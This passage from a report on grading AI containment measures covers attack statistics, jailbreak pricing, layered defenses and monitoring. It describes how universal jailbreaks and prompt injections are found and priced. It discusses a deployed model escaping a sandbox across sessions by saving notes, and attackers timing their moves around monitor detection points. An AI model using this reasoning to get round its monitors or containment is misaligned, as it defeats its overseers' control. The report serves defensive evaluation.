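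The newer *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the repeated-attempt formula to prompts. If *q* is the share of test prompts whose risk exceeds some threshold, the chance that *n* new prompts include at least one such prompt is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Developers have also begun to publish forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behavior, made by simulating the model's use on internal coding work.

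Both forecasting methods assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues considered only misusers who don't adapt. A determined adversary would search for prompts unlike those in the test, so the forecasts suit ordinary use better than attacks. They are also hard to apply to a sandbox, because an escape may take hundreds of steps and nobody can calculate its probability from one response. The grader usually has to count successful attempts instead, and often no attempt succeeds.

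### What a clean test proves

If *n* independent attempts all fail, *p* may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is approximately 3/*n*. After 300 failed attempts, *p* could still be 1%, and an adversary with 1,000 attempts would then have a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once.

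| Clean attempts in the test | Upper bound on *p* | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |

The testers would need about 58,000 clean attempts to bring the last column down to 5%, which is rarely practical when each attempt takes hours.

The bound is the highest value of *p* reasonably consistent with the test, and the true value may be far lower or zero. But repeated failure alone can't show that *p* is zero, so a test in which every attempt fails doesn't replace checking the assumption behind a barrier. Such a test does provide some evidence that the grader hasn't overlooked another way out.

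The invented report on the company's coding agent described 400 runs, of which 30 ended in refusal. Based on the other 370, the upper bound on the chance of getting the file out was about 0.8% per attempt. At that rate, a malicious developer with 50 attempts would have a 33% chance of succeeding, and an outsider who took control of the agent in 500 sessions would have a 98% chance. The report therefore supports a much stronger claim about the developer than about the outsider.

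The bound also depends on counting *n* correctly. In Anthropic's test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, when the agent had the company's strongest safeguards. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound is 0.27%. If the ten attempts in a scenario nearly always succeed or fail together, *n* is effectively 110 and the bound is 2.7%. The testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't rule out a better attack aimed at the newer one.

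The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection rested on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one attempt, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. In a later test of 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with the strongest safeguards, but attacks succeeded in 7 scenarios with safeguards off. Zero successes is an impressive result for the protected product, but weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

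### When attempts are not independent

The hazard gives a version of the formula that doesn't require independence. If *hᵢ* is the chance that attempt *i* succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *hₖ*)

When an adversary learns from failure, its chance of success rises with each attempt. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure adds 0.1 percentage points to the next. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then over 99%, compared with 9.5% if the chance stayed at 0.1%. A larger token budget can have a similar effect by letting a model learn more within each attempt.

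Repeating an attempt may not improve its odds of success. A fixed network rule that rejects an address once will reject it every time, so a thousand identical requests amount to one test. Language models often respond differently to the same text, so an attack that fails against a filter built from one can succeed when repeated. A grader should count only distinct attempts against a fixed rule, but may also count repeats against a measure that behaves randomly.

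A patch lowers the hazard only for the attempts that follow it. If *p* is 1% for the first 50 attempts and a repair then cuts it to 0.1%, an adversary with 1,000 attempts still has a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. About 40 of those percentage points come from the attempts before the repair, and the rest come from the weakness that remains. Results from before and after a repair can't be pooled, because they describe different measures.

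Lockouts cap the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an account that locks permanently after five failures gives the adversary a 4.9% chance of getting through. With 100 accounts, the chance rises above 99%, so the value of the lockout depends on how hard it is to get more accounts and whether anyone notices the pattern of lockouts.

Targets can also fail together. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows it. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of following it. If they respond independently, about ten will almost certainly be compromised. If they all run the same model and respond identically, there is a 99% chance that none will be compromised and a 1% chance that all thousand will. The average is ten in both cases, but losing all thousand is a realistic risk only in the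 second.

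## Putting a price on defeat

An attack that works once in a hundred attempts is a serious threat if each attempt costs a cent, and a much smaller one if each costs $10,000. To grade a measure, the grader needs to estimate the money, time and skill an adversary would need to defeat it, as well as the attack's success rate. Makers of safes rated their products this way long before anyone had to contain an AI agent.

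### Minutes and resistance units

Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), the American standard known as UL 687, classifies safes by the tools they resist and for how long. A TL-15 safe must hold out against tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30, while the TRTL classes add cutting torches. The minutes are "net working time", meaning that the clock stops whenever the tool leaves the safe, according to Safe & Vault Store, a retailer. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand. A real burglary therefore usually takes much longer than the rated time. At the bottom of the market, the retailer says, a "residential security container" only has to survive five minutes against one person with a hammer and a crowbar.

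A burglar who needs half an hour with a quiet hand tool has a different problem from one who needs half an hour with a roaring torch. The European standard EN 1143-1 puts both on one scale. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, which measures strength in resistance units:

resistance = (minutes of work × tool coefficient) + sum of the tools' basic values

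The coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that makes detection more likely. It runs from 5 units a minute for small hand tools to 35 for the heaviest equipment. The basic value is a fixed number for each tool, reflecting how hard it is to obtain, carry and use. If the testers use several tools, they add up the basic values and apply the highest coefficient to all the minutes.

A short crowbar has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 5, so ten minutes' work with it scores 55. A powerful oxygen cutter has a coefficient of 15 and a basic value of 42, so ten minutes scores 192, not counting accessories. A grade III safe must score at least 120 units before the testers make an opening about 35 centimeters across or get the door open, which is 23 minutes with the crowbar or just over five with the cutter. Grade 0 requires 30 units and grade X requires 1,350.

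The testers must choose the tools and plan of attack they think will produce the lowest score, and make extra attempts wherever a different construction might be weaker. This is a good rule for any test of strength, because a burglar will also look for the weak spot.

A grader of AI measures could borrow the formula's structure. Getting access to a capable model, opening accounts and writing attack software would each add a fixed number of points. Each attempt would add more points, with a higher coefficient for attempts that a monitor is likely to notice. The weights would be a matter of judgment, as they are for safes, so the grader would have to publish them with the score.

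### Scoring an attacker in points

Common Criteria is an international system for certifying the security of technology products. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) includes a table for rating "attack potential", the effort an attack requires. An evaluator scores five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, then rising to 19 for more than six months |
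| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

A total below 10 means the attack requires only Basic potential. Totals of 10–13 are Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The product is rated one step below the easiest attack that works, because a product that can be defeated by a Moderate attack resists only attackers below that level.

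The table below gives hypothetical scores for an outsider who wants to get a file out of the invented company's coding agent by finding a flaw in the container software. In the first column, the attacker is a skilled person working without AI. In the second, the attacker has a commercial AI model that is as good at this work as a human expert.

| Factor | Without AI | With an expert-level model |
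|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted, since the attack needs the company's settings: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate, since the attack needs dozens of live sessions: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialized, a large custom test program: 4 | Standard, since the model writes the program: 0 |
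| Total | 24, High | 11, Enhanced-Basic |

The sandbox has not changed, but its rating falls from resisting Moderate attackers to resisting only Basic ones. The model saves time, replaces some of the expertise and builds the equipment, which accounts for all 13 points. The other two factors stay the same because they depend on access to the company's settings and to sessions in which to use them, which the model needs however skilled it is.

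But those two factors can also fall. If the attacker can build their own copy of the sandbox and practice on it, a few live sessions may be enough. That lowers the window of opportunity from 4 points to 1 and brings the total to 8, which puts the attack in the lowest category. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists access to samples of the product as a separate factor, but samples of a software sandbox are often free.

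The evaluator also has to decide what kind of equipment an AI model is. A model that anybody can rent is standard equipment. If only a few vetted companies can use the necessary model, it might count as specialized, and the second total would be 15, or Moderate. That rating would last only until a similar model went on sale.

The table counts elapsed time but has no separate factor for money, so a thousand copies of an AI model working for a day score the same as one copy. Graders should therefore write the cost of running the model beside the total. The points only rank attacks by difficulty, so a score of 24 doesn't mean an attack is twice as hard as one that scores 12.

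A certificate covers only the attackers that the evaluator considered. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from FMV, the Swedish defense procurement agency that runs the country's certification scheme, gives AVA_VAN.2 as an example. This level of testing provides assurance against attackers with Basic potential but does not cover attacks that need Moderate potential or more. A buyer who sees "certified" on a product has to find out the level.

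### Hours, breaches and bounties

Researchers have tried to measure the effort of an attack directly instead of assigning points to it. In 2000, Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed "adversary work factor" as a metric, drawing on red team exercises for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organizers of these exercises could record how much work the attackers put in. Running the same exercise with and without a defense gives an estimate of how much work the defense adds. The method is simple and still useful, but it measures one team on one occasion, and a better team might have needed half the time.

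Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson had already studied how attackers' effort relates to breaches. In experiments published in 1997, they had students attack a computer system at a Swedish university and report their time and any breaches. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that an attacker goes through three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare because the attacker doesn't yet know enough. In the standard phase, the attacker tries known methods and breaches come much faster. Once the known methods run out, the attacker has to invent new ones, and breaches become rare again.

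In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour stayed constant. If the mean time is *m* hours, the chance of at least one breach in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). With a mean of four hours, an attacker has an 86% chance of succeeding within eight, so the defense adds a measurable delay and counts as friction.

The innovative phase is closer to the search for a flaw in a barrier, and a mean time from the standard phase does not predict how long the innovative phase will last. A tester who reports "four hours per breach" should therefore say which phase the breaches came from. AI models may also almost eliminate the learning phase, since their training already covers the published methods.

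Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, suggested in 2002 that a market could measure the cost of finding a flaw in a product. A company offers a reward for a new way to break its product and raises it until somebody claims it. If $50,000 goes unclaimed, apparently nobody who knows about the offer can find a flaw for much less than that. Once somebody claims the reward, the company has an upper limit on the cost of finding that flaw. The price of a working exploit from a broker gives similar information. RAND estimates that price at $500,000 for a way to break into a web browser.

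A market price is useful mainly because it reflects the work of many people the company could never have hired. But an unclaimed reward may only mean that few capable people heard about it, or that anyone who found the flaw could sell it to somebody else for more. The price also depends on demand. An exploit for a popular product can be expensive because many people want it, while one for an obscure product may be cheap even if it was hard to find.

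### The cost of a universal jailbreak

Testers often assess the filters and training that stop AI models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks by measuring the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a reusable input pattern that makes a model comply with most harmful requests in a domain. AISI counts the hours its experts need to find one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes with the first model and more than seven hours with the second, roughly 40 times as long. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

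The increase shows that developers can make these attacks much harder. But seven hours is less than one working day, and at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour would cost $1,400. Few people have the expertise to work that fast, so the figure understates the cost for an amateur, who might take weeks or never succeed. Expert hours are most useful for comparing models tested by the same team in the same period.

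FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, publishes prices in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested the main models of four companies in June and July 2026. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations largely at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

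The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues used three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried each combination on 8 requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests, again requiring success on half.
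3. They ran the rest on all 72 requests and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75%, or 54 requests.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

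A combination counts here if it was universal in at least one domain. The averages are the search's cost divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so the whole random search apparently cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. By RAND's categories, even an amateur with $1,000 could afford a jailbreak for either model, given the same software.

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker on Grok would expect to try about 16 random combinations before finding one that worked, but would usually need only one or two from the expert's list. The success rates of the two lists rose and fell together across models and domains, which suggests that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. Timm and colleagues did not estimate what the expert's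 experience would cost, so the dollar figures describe an attacker who has good tools but lacks the expert's judgment.

#### From an average to the price of one

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so an appendix estimates what it would cost to find the first. The imagined attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and pays for a full test of 103 only if at least half of the 8 succeed. The full test is that long because the attacker wants to be able to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The estimate is roughly:

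price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried

Suppose a request costs 10 cents, a fifth of the combinations pass the first screen, and one in 50 is universal. Each combination then takes 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 requests on average, so testing 50 combinations takes 1,350 requests and costs $135.

Timm and colleagues then raise the estimate if the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, reasoning that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. This makes sense for repairs, since one patch might stop all ten, but it is a less convincing reason to raise the price, because a random search finds ten near-copies just as easily as ten different jailbreaks.

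The estimates range from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the quick screen would typically pay about six times as much on Grok and eight times as much on Gemini. Changing this and other settings greatly changed the estimates but never the order of the models.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. For each domain where it found none, the leaderboard gives a lower bound of $14,200, using the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule for clean tests. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker using random search would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

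The bound is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biological results of the two weaker models, so it can't be used to rank them. A longer search that also found nothing would have raised it without any change to the models. It applies only to an attacker who searches the same pool in the same way, and one with a better method might succeed while spending far less.

The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If the same miss rate applied throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. But nobody directly checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks may be less useful to an attacker than they seem.

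### Average spending divided by success rate

FAR.AI's headline figures are examples of a general formula. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, set it out while testing a defense against jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation. If an attacker takes on *N* targets, spends *b* on each on average and succeeds on a share *s* of them, the total spending is *N* × *b* and the number of successes is *N* × *s*. The number of targets cancels out:

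cost per success = *b* / *s*

The average cost per success has to include the money spent on failures. Say an attacker breaks 10 of 100 targets at $5 each and gives up on the other 90 after spending $50 on each. A careless report might give the price as $5, but the attacker spent $4,550 in total, or $455 per success.

Miah and colleagues measure how many times more expensive a defense makes an attack by dividing the cost per success with the defense by the cost without it. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to look for signs of manipulation in a conversation before answering, and ran seven automated attacks on 120 harmful tasks. The defense multiplied the cost per success by 3.1 for the attack it hindered least and by 122 for the one it hindered most.

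The ratio is easier to judge when split into its two parts. For the ICON attack, the factor of 122 is the product of a fall in the success rate from 86.7% to 1.7%, a factor of about 51, and a rise in average spending by a factor of about 2.4. Spending rose because an attacker who fails keeps trying until the budget runs out. But 1.7% of 120 tasks is only two successes. With one success, the factor would have been around 240, and with three, around 80. A large multiplier based on so few successes shows that the defense helped a lot, but doesn't give a precise estimate of how much.

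The ratio also depends on when the attacker gives up. A more persistent attacker uses more effort on each failed attack but may also succeed more often, so a grader should always report the limit on effort. Miah and colleagues measured effort in turns for some attacks and in whole attempts or rounds of revision for others. A multiplier compares the same attack with and without the defense, so it can't show which attack takes the least effort.

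### Comparing attacks at equal compute

To find the attack that takes the least work, a grader needs to measure every attack in the same unit. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and explicitly presents this as a way to apply the work factor to language models. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2 × *N* × *L* operations to process *L* tokens, or pieces of text. An attack's total compute is the sum of the operations of every model involved, including any that writes the prompts or judges the answers.

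They then plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average compute spent so far, and read off the compute at which half the requests have succeeded. A lower figure means a more efficient attack.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three kinds of attack on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per request. One applies ready-made templates. Another has a second model rewrite the prompt after each failure. The third is a mathematical search that requires access to the target model's internals. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations, with the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within ten steps in brackets.

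| Target model | Templates | Rewriting by a second model | Mathematical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | Never reached (36%) |
| The same model after extra safety training | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

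On the smallest model, the success rates after ten steps are identical, but the mathematical search needs more than twice as much compute as the templates. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it needs about 18 times as much and succeeds less often. Reporting only success rates after ten steps would hide most of that difference.

The extra safety training for Qwen3 made the rewriting attack 43% more expensive but the template attack only 16% more expensive, and it seems to have made the mathematical search easier. The training greatly reduced how often the rewriting attack succeeded within ten steps, but it would barely hinder an attacker who uses templates.

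A computer chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would do the work behind the 22.8 figure in about a quarter of a second, and the work behind the 399.7 figure in four seconds. All the attacks in the table are practically free for anybody who has the hardware. The comparison is useful for ranking attacks and defenses, but in absolute terms these defenses add almost nothing to the computation an attacker needs. Larger commercial models, which also have filters around them, would take more computation to attack.

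Compute is a good unit because it doesn't depend on the chip or on this month's prices. But it leaves out the attacker's time, the work of inventing the method and the accounts a provider might close. Those omissions matter little when a model carries out the attack alone, but they could be most of what the attack requires when it needs a week of an expert's attention.

### How a price can mislead

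All these prices are for defeating a measure once, but many attacks are reusable. If it costs $278 to find a universal jailbreak and a cent to use it, 10,000 uses cost $378, or less than four cents each. A flaw in a sandbox can also be reused. In the Common Criteria example, the attack scored 24 points for a skilled person who had to find the flaw. If that person published a complete program, settings included, a layman could run it the same day with ordinary equipment, and only the 4 points for the window of opportunity would remain.

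Evaluators of smart cards have long scored the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, and AI containment measures need the same two scores. The effort required for the first defeat matters most if the company would notice it and repair the flaw quickly. If nobody would notice, the effort of repeating the attack is the better guide. An attacker may also do the hardest part on a different system. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared the mathematical attack on one open model and used it against another. It succeeded on only 15% of requests, but the target's owner could not have seen the preparation.

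Averaging over different attacks can hide the easiest one. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed rises by a factor of 20 for the mathematical search and 2.8 for the templates. A developer who averaged the two factors could advertise a model that is 11 times harder to break, but an attacker would use the templates, so the relevant figure is 2.8. The grader should measure the effort each known attack takes separately and base the grade on the lowest, as safe testers do.

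Even the lowest estimate of the effort needed to defeat a barrier covers only the routes that somebody tried. EN 1143-1 forbids testers to pick or manipulate the lock, so a safe's grade doesn't show whether it would resist a burglar who is good with locks. A separate standard covers locks. A TL-30 label covers only the door and front face, so a buyer worried about the other sides needs the class marked X6.

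The most important attacks FAR.AI left out of its test are those that adjust to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running them across so many combinations would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so the exclusion favors Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the most. FAR.AI rightly presents its test as only a minimum standard.

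If testers defeat a measure for $500, they have found an upper limit on the price of defeat. An equally equipped adversary needs to pay no more than about $500, and perhaps much less by a route the testers missed. If testers spend $14,200 and fail, they have learned only that their own method costs more than that. The grader shouldn't report $14,200 as the strength of the measure, because another method may cost less.

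Finally, a price means little until the grader compares it with what the adversary would gain. Insurers make this comparison for safes. British insurance guidance, which Standards Malaysia reproduces, recommends keeping about 16 times as much value in a grade V safe as in a grade 0 safe, while the grade V safe's resistance to a complete break-in is nine times as high. If defeating the coding agent's container costs $20,000 and a competitor would pay $500,000 for the source code, the container won't deter a thief who can raise the money. If the agent can reach only a test file worth $200, the same container is more than good enough. A company can therefore make theft less worthwhile by giving the agent access to less that is worth stealing, without strengthening the measure.

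Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic adversaries instead of making them impossible. This works well against thieves, who want a profit, but badly against somebody who wants to build a weapon. That person may spend everything they have, and the harm they do to others is unrelated to what they paid. For such an adversary, the grader should compare the cost of the attack with the adversary's whole budget. An attack that costs at least $14,200 is beyond the $10,000 budget of RAND's second category, but it would take only a small fraction of a criminal syndicate's $1 million.

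The deployed model neither sells what it takes nor pays for its attempts, so the grader should measure the effort of an escape in tokens and compare it with the token budget of a session and the number of sessions in a year. If an escape takes 50 million tokens on average and each session allows 2 million, a single session will rarely be enough. But if the model can save notes that later sessions can read, 25 sessions might achieve as much as one long one.

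## Grading measures together: layers, alarms and response

Most AI agents run behind several containment measures. A coding agent may have a filter that checks its commands, a container that limits which files it can reach and a network rule that limits the container's connections, and the company wants one grade for all three. To give that grade, the grader has to know how the measures fail together and whether anyone would notice an attack in time to stop it.

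### When layers multiply and when they add

Security engineers call the use of several layers "defense in depth". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the layers fail independently, an attack's chance of getting past all of them is the product of its chances of getting past each one. Three independent layers that each let through 1% of attacks would together let through 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

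That figure applies when the attacker has to beat all three layers in one blind attempt. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which here is a million. The attacker needs far fewer if they can tell when a layer has failed and keep what they have gained, because they can then work on one layer at a time:

all at once, blind: 1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × 1/*p*₃ = 1,000,000 attempts

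one at a time, with feedback: 1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + 1/*p*₃ = 300 attempts

A fourth layer of the same strength would raise the blind total to 100 million, but the total with feedback only to 400.

The designers of Wi-Fi Protected Setup accidentally gave attackers this kind of feedback. The system let people join a home wireless network with the router's eight-digit PIN, and eight digits give 100 million possibilities. But the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) reports that the router's replies revealed whether the first four digits were correct. An attacker could therefore search for each half separately. The last digit was a checksum that anyone could calculate from the others, so the second half had only three unknown digits. The search took at most 10⁴ + 10³ = 11,000 guesses.

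The checksum alone would have cut the search only to ten million guesses. Checking the halves separately cut it by a further factor of about 900. The manufacturer Technicolor locked its routers for five minutes after five wrong guesses and found that trying every PIN would take about 7.9 days. With the same lockout, ten million guesses would have taken nearly 20 years.

An AI product gives an attacker similar feedback if its error messages name the layer that blocked a request. Whether the attacker also keeps their progress depends on the layer. Someone who has escaped from a container can stay outside it while they work on the network rule. But if a filter can respond differently to the same text, getting past it once doesn't guarantee getting past it again.

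A company can sometimes restore the multiplying effect of its layers by wording every refusal the same way, or by rebuilding the container after each session so that an attacker has to start over. Identical refusals help less against an attacker who can build a copy of the system and study its layers there.

Layers also multiply only if every route to the target crosses all of them. In their *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* for Sandia National Laboratories, Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007) recommend drawing a facility as a series of areas with protection between them, then looking for shortcuts. For example, if the outer building and the innermost enclosure share a wall, an intruder can go through it and skip the layers in between. They judge the system by the path on which guards are least likely to stop the intruder. By the same rule, if an agent has three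 layers between it and the internet but can also send email through a support tool with one layer, the company should grade the containment as one layer.

### Shared failures

Suppose that in one attempt in a thousand, a single fault defeats all three layers together. The attacker might have obtained an administrator's password that switches them all off. The chance of getting through is then:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.1%

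This is about 1,000 times the one-in-a-million figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared fault. If the company made each layer ten times stronger, the independent part would fall to one in a billion and the total would still be 0.1%.

A shared failure rate of 0.1% isn't pessimistic. Reliability engineers use a "beta factor" for the share of a component's failures that affect all similar components at once. If each layer fails 1% of the time, a beta factor of 10% gives a shared failure rate of 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time, the same as a single technique, in the extreme case where they always fail together.

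*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that measured how often layers of an AI defense fail together. An adaptive attacker tried to get past seven layers of jailbreak defense around one open model. The experimenters calculated φ, a correlation that is 0 when two layers fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the 15 pairs they could measure. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, both will miss 1 attack in 10,000. If φ is 0.30, both will miss 31 in 10,000, and if it is 0.75, both will miss 75 in 10,000.

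Nearly all of these correlations disappeared when the experimenters compared attacks of similar difficulty. This suggests the layers failed together mainly because some attacks were hard for all of them to stop. Suppose a tenth of attacks are hard, and each of three layers misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each layer then misses 1% of attacks overall, and all three miss 0.1 × 0.1³, or one in 10,000 attacks. An attacker who sends only hard attacks will get through once in 1,000 attempts. The experimenters couldn't establish whether particular kinds of layer also share weaknesses, because the answer changed with how they labeled the results.

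Anthropic's study of 1,053 dangerous commands contains a milder example. The human testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If people and the classifier had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did.

Separately built layers help less than one might expect. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write versions of the same program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that AI makes this problem worse when models from one family write the software, defend it and test it. If the family has a blind spot, the model that writes the code can introduce a flaw that the other two miss. Switching vendors only partly solves this, since *Evaluate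 the Stack, Not the Layer* notes that researchers have also found correlated errors between models from different companies. Different kinds of measures, such as a classifier and a missing network path, have much less in common than two classifiers do.

No ordinary test can confirm a combined failure rate of one in a million, because by the 3/*n* rule that would take about three million attempts without a failure. A grader who reports such a figure is therefore mostly assuming that the layers fail independently, and should check that assumption in two ways. One is to list the accounts, software, settings and AI models each layer depends on, and look for any that layers share. The other is to run the same attacks against every layer, including attacks that an outer layer would have stopped, and count how often the layers fail together.

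The list should include alarms too, because an alarm running on the same machine as the agent may fail along with the container. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI recommends independent controls for preventing an attack, detecting it and limiting the damage.

### Delay after an alarm

Friction gives defenders time, which is valuable only if they know they need to use it. People who guard buildings have worked this way for decades. In *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, Purvis (2013) interviewed Mary Lynn Garcia, formerly of Sandia, whose textbook on physical protection includes the principle that "delay without detection is not effective". Garcia said that if the police need 20 minutes to arrive, the building needs more than 20 minutes of delay. Whitehead and colleagues call delay before detection "of no value".

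The security writer Winn Schwartau applied the idea to computer networks in the late 1990s under the name "time-based security". A system is secure if

*P* > *D* + *R*

where *P* is how long the protection holds, *D* is the time to detect the attack and *R* is the time to react.

Suppose an intruder has to complete three steps that take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and guards arrive 40 minutes after an alarm. If the alarm sounds just before the second step, the intruder has 50 minutes of work left, so the guards arrive with 10 minutes to spare. An intruder who works ten times faster needs only 5 minutes and finishes 35 minutes before the guards arrive.

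| Alarm sounds | Work left for the ordinary intruder | Result | Work left for the faster intruder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 60 minutes | Guards arrive in time | 6 minutes | Too late |
| Before step 2 | 50 minutes | Guards arrive in time | 5 minutes | Too late |
| Before step 3 | 30 minutes | Too late | 3 minutes | Too late |

With the alarm before the second step, doubling the time the first step takes wouldn't help the guards. Moving the alarm earlier or adding time to a later step would. Whitehead and colleagues call the last point at which an alarm still leaves enough time the "critical detection point", and they recommend calculating the chance of detecting the intruder before then.

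Suppose the sensors before the three steps have 50%, 60% and 90% chances of detecting the intruder. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 98%. But the third sensor detects the ordinary intruder too late for the response to succeed, so the chance of stopping that intruder is only 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%. The chance of stopping the faster intruder is zero. Cutting the response time to four minutes would raise it to 80%.

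An intruder who knows this will move quietly until the critical detection point and then rush. A test of an AI agent's monitoring should include an attacker who does the same.

#### When the delay is too short

Schwartau doubted that anyone could measure how long a network's protection would hold and suggested assuming *P* is zero. *D* + *R* becomes the "exposure", the time an attacker has before anybody stops them. In one example, the system detects an attack in 10 seconds, but notifying somebody takes two minutes, getting that person to a computer takes five, and fixing the problem takes two. The exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and the company has to ask how much damage an attacker could do in that time.

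Friction can limit that damage. In 9 minutes and 10 seconds, a path throttled to one megabyte a minute would leak about nine megabytes of the one-gigabyte file in the earlier example. An ordinary 100-megabit connection would leak the whole file in 80 seconds. The throttle would not protect a password, which is small enough to get out almost immediately.

If an action can't proceed until a check is complete, responders don't have to race the attacker. Whitehead and colleagues want nobody to enter a nuclear plant until the checks are complete. A classifier that examines an agent's command before it runs works the same way, while a monitor that reads the log afterwards relies on somebody responding quickly. For a check that holds the action, the grader needs to know how often it misses an attack, but can ignore how fast people respond to the attacks it catches.

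#### False alarms

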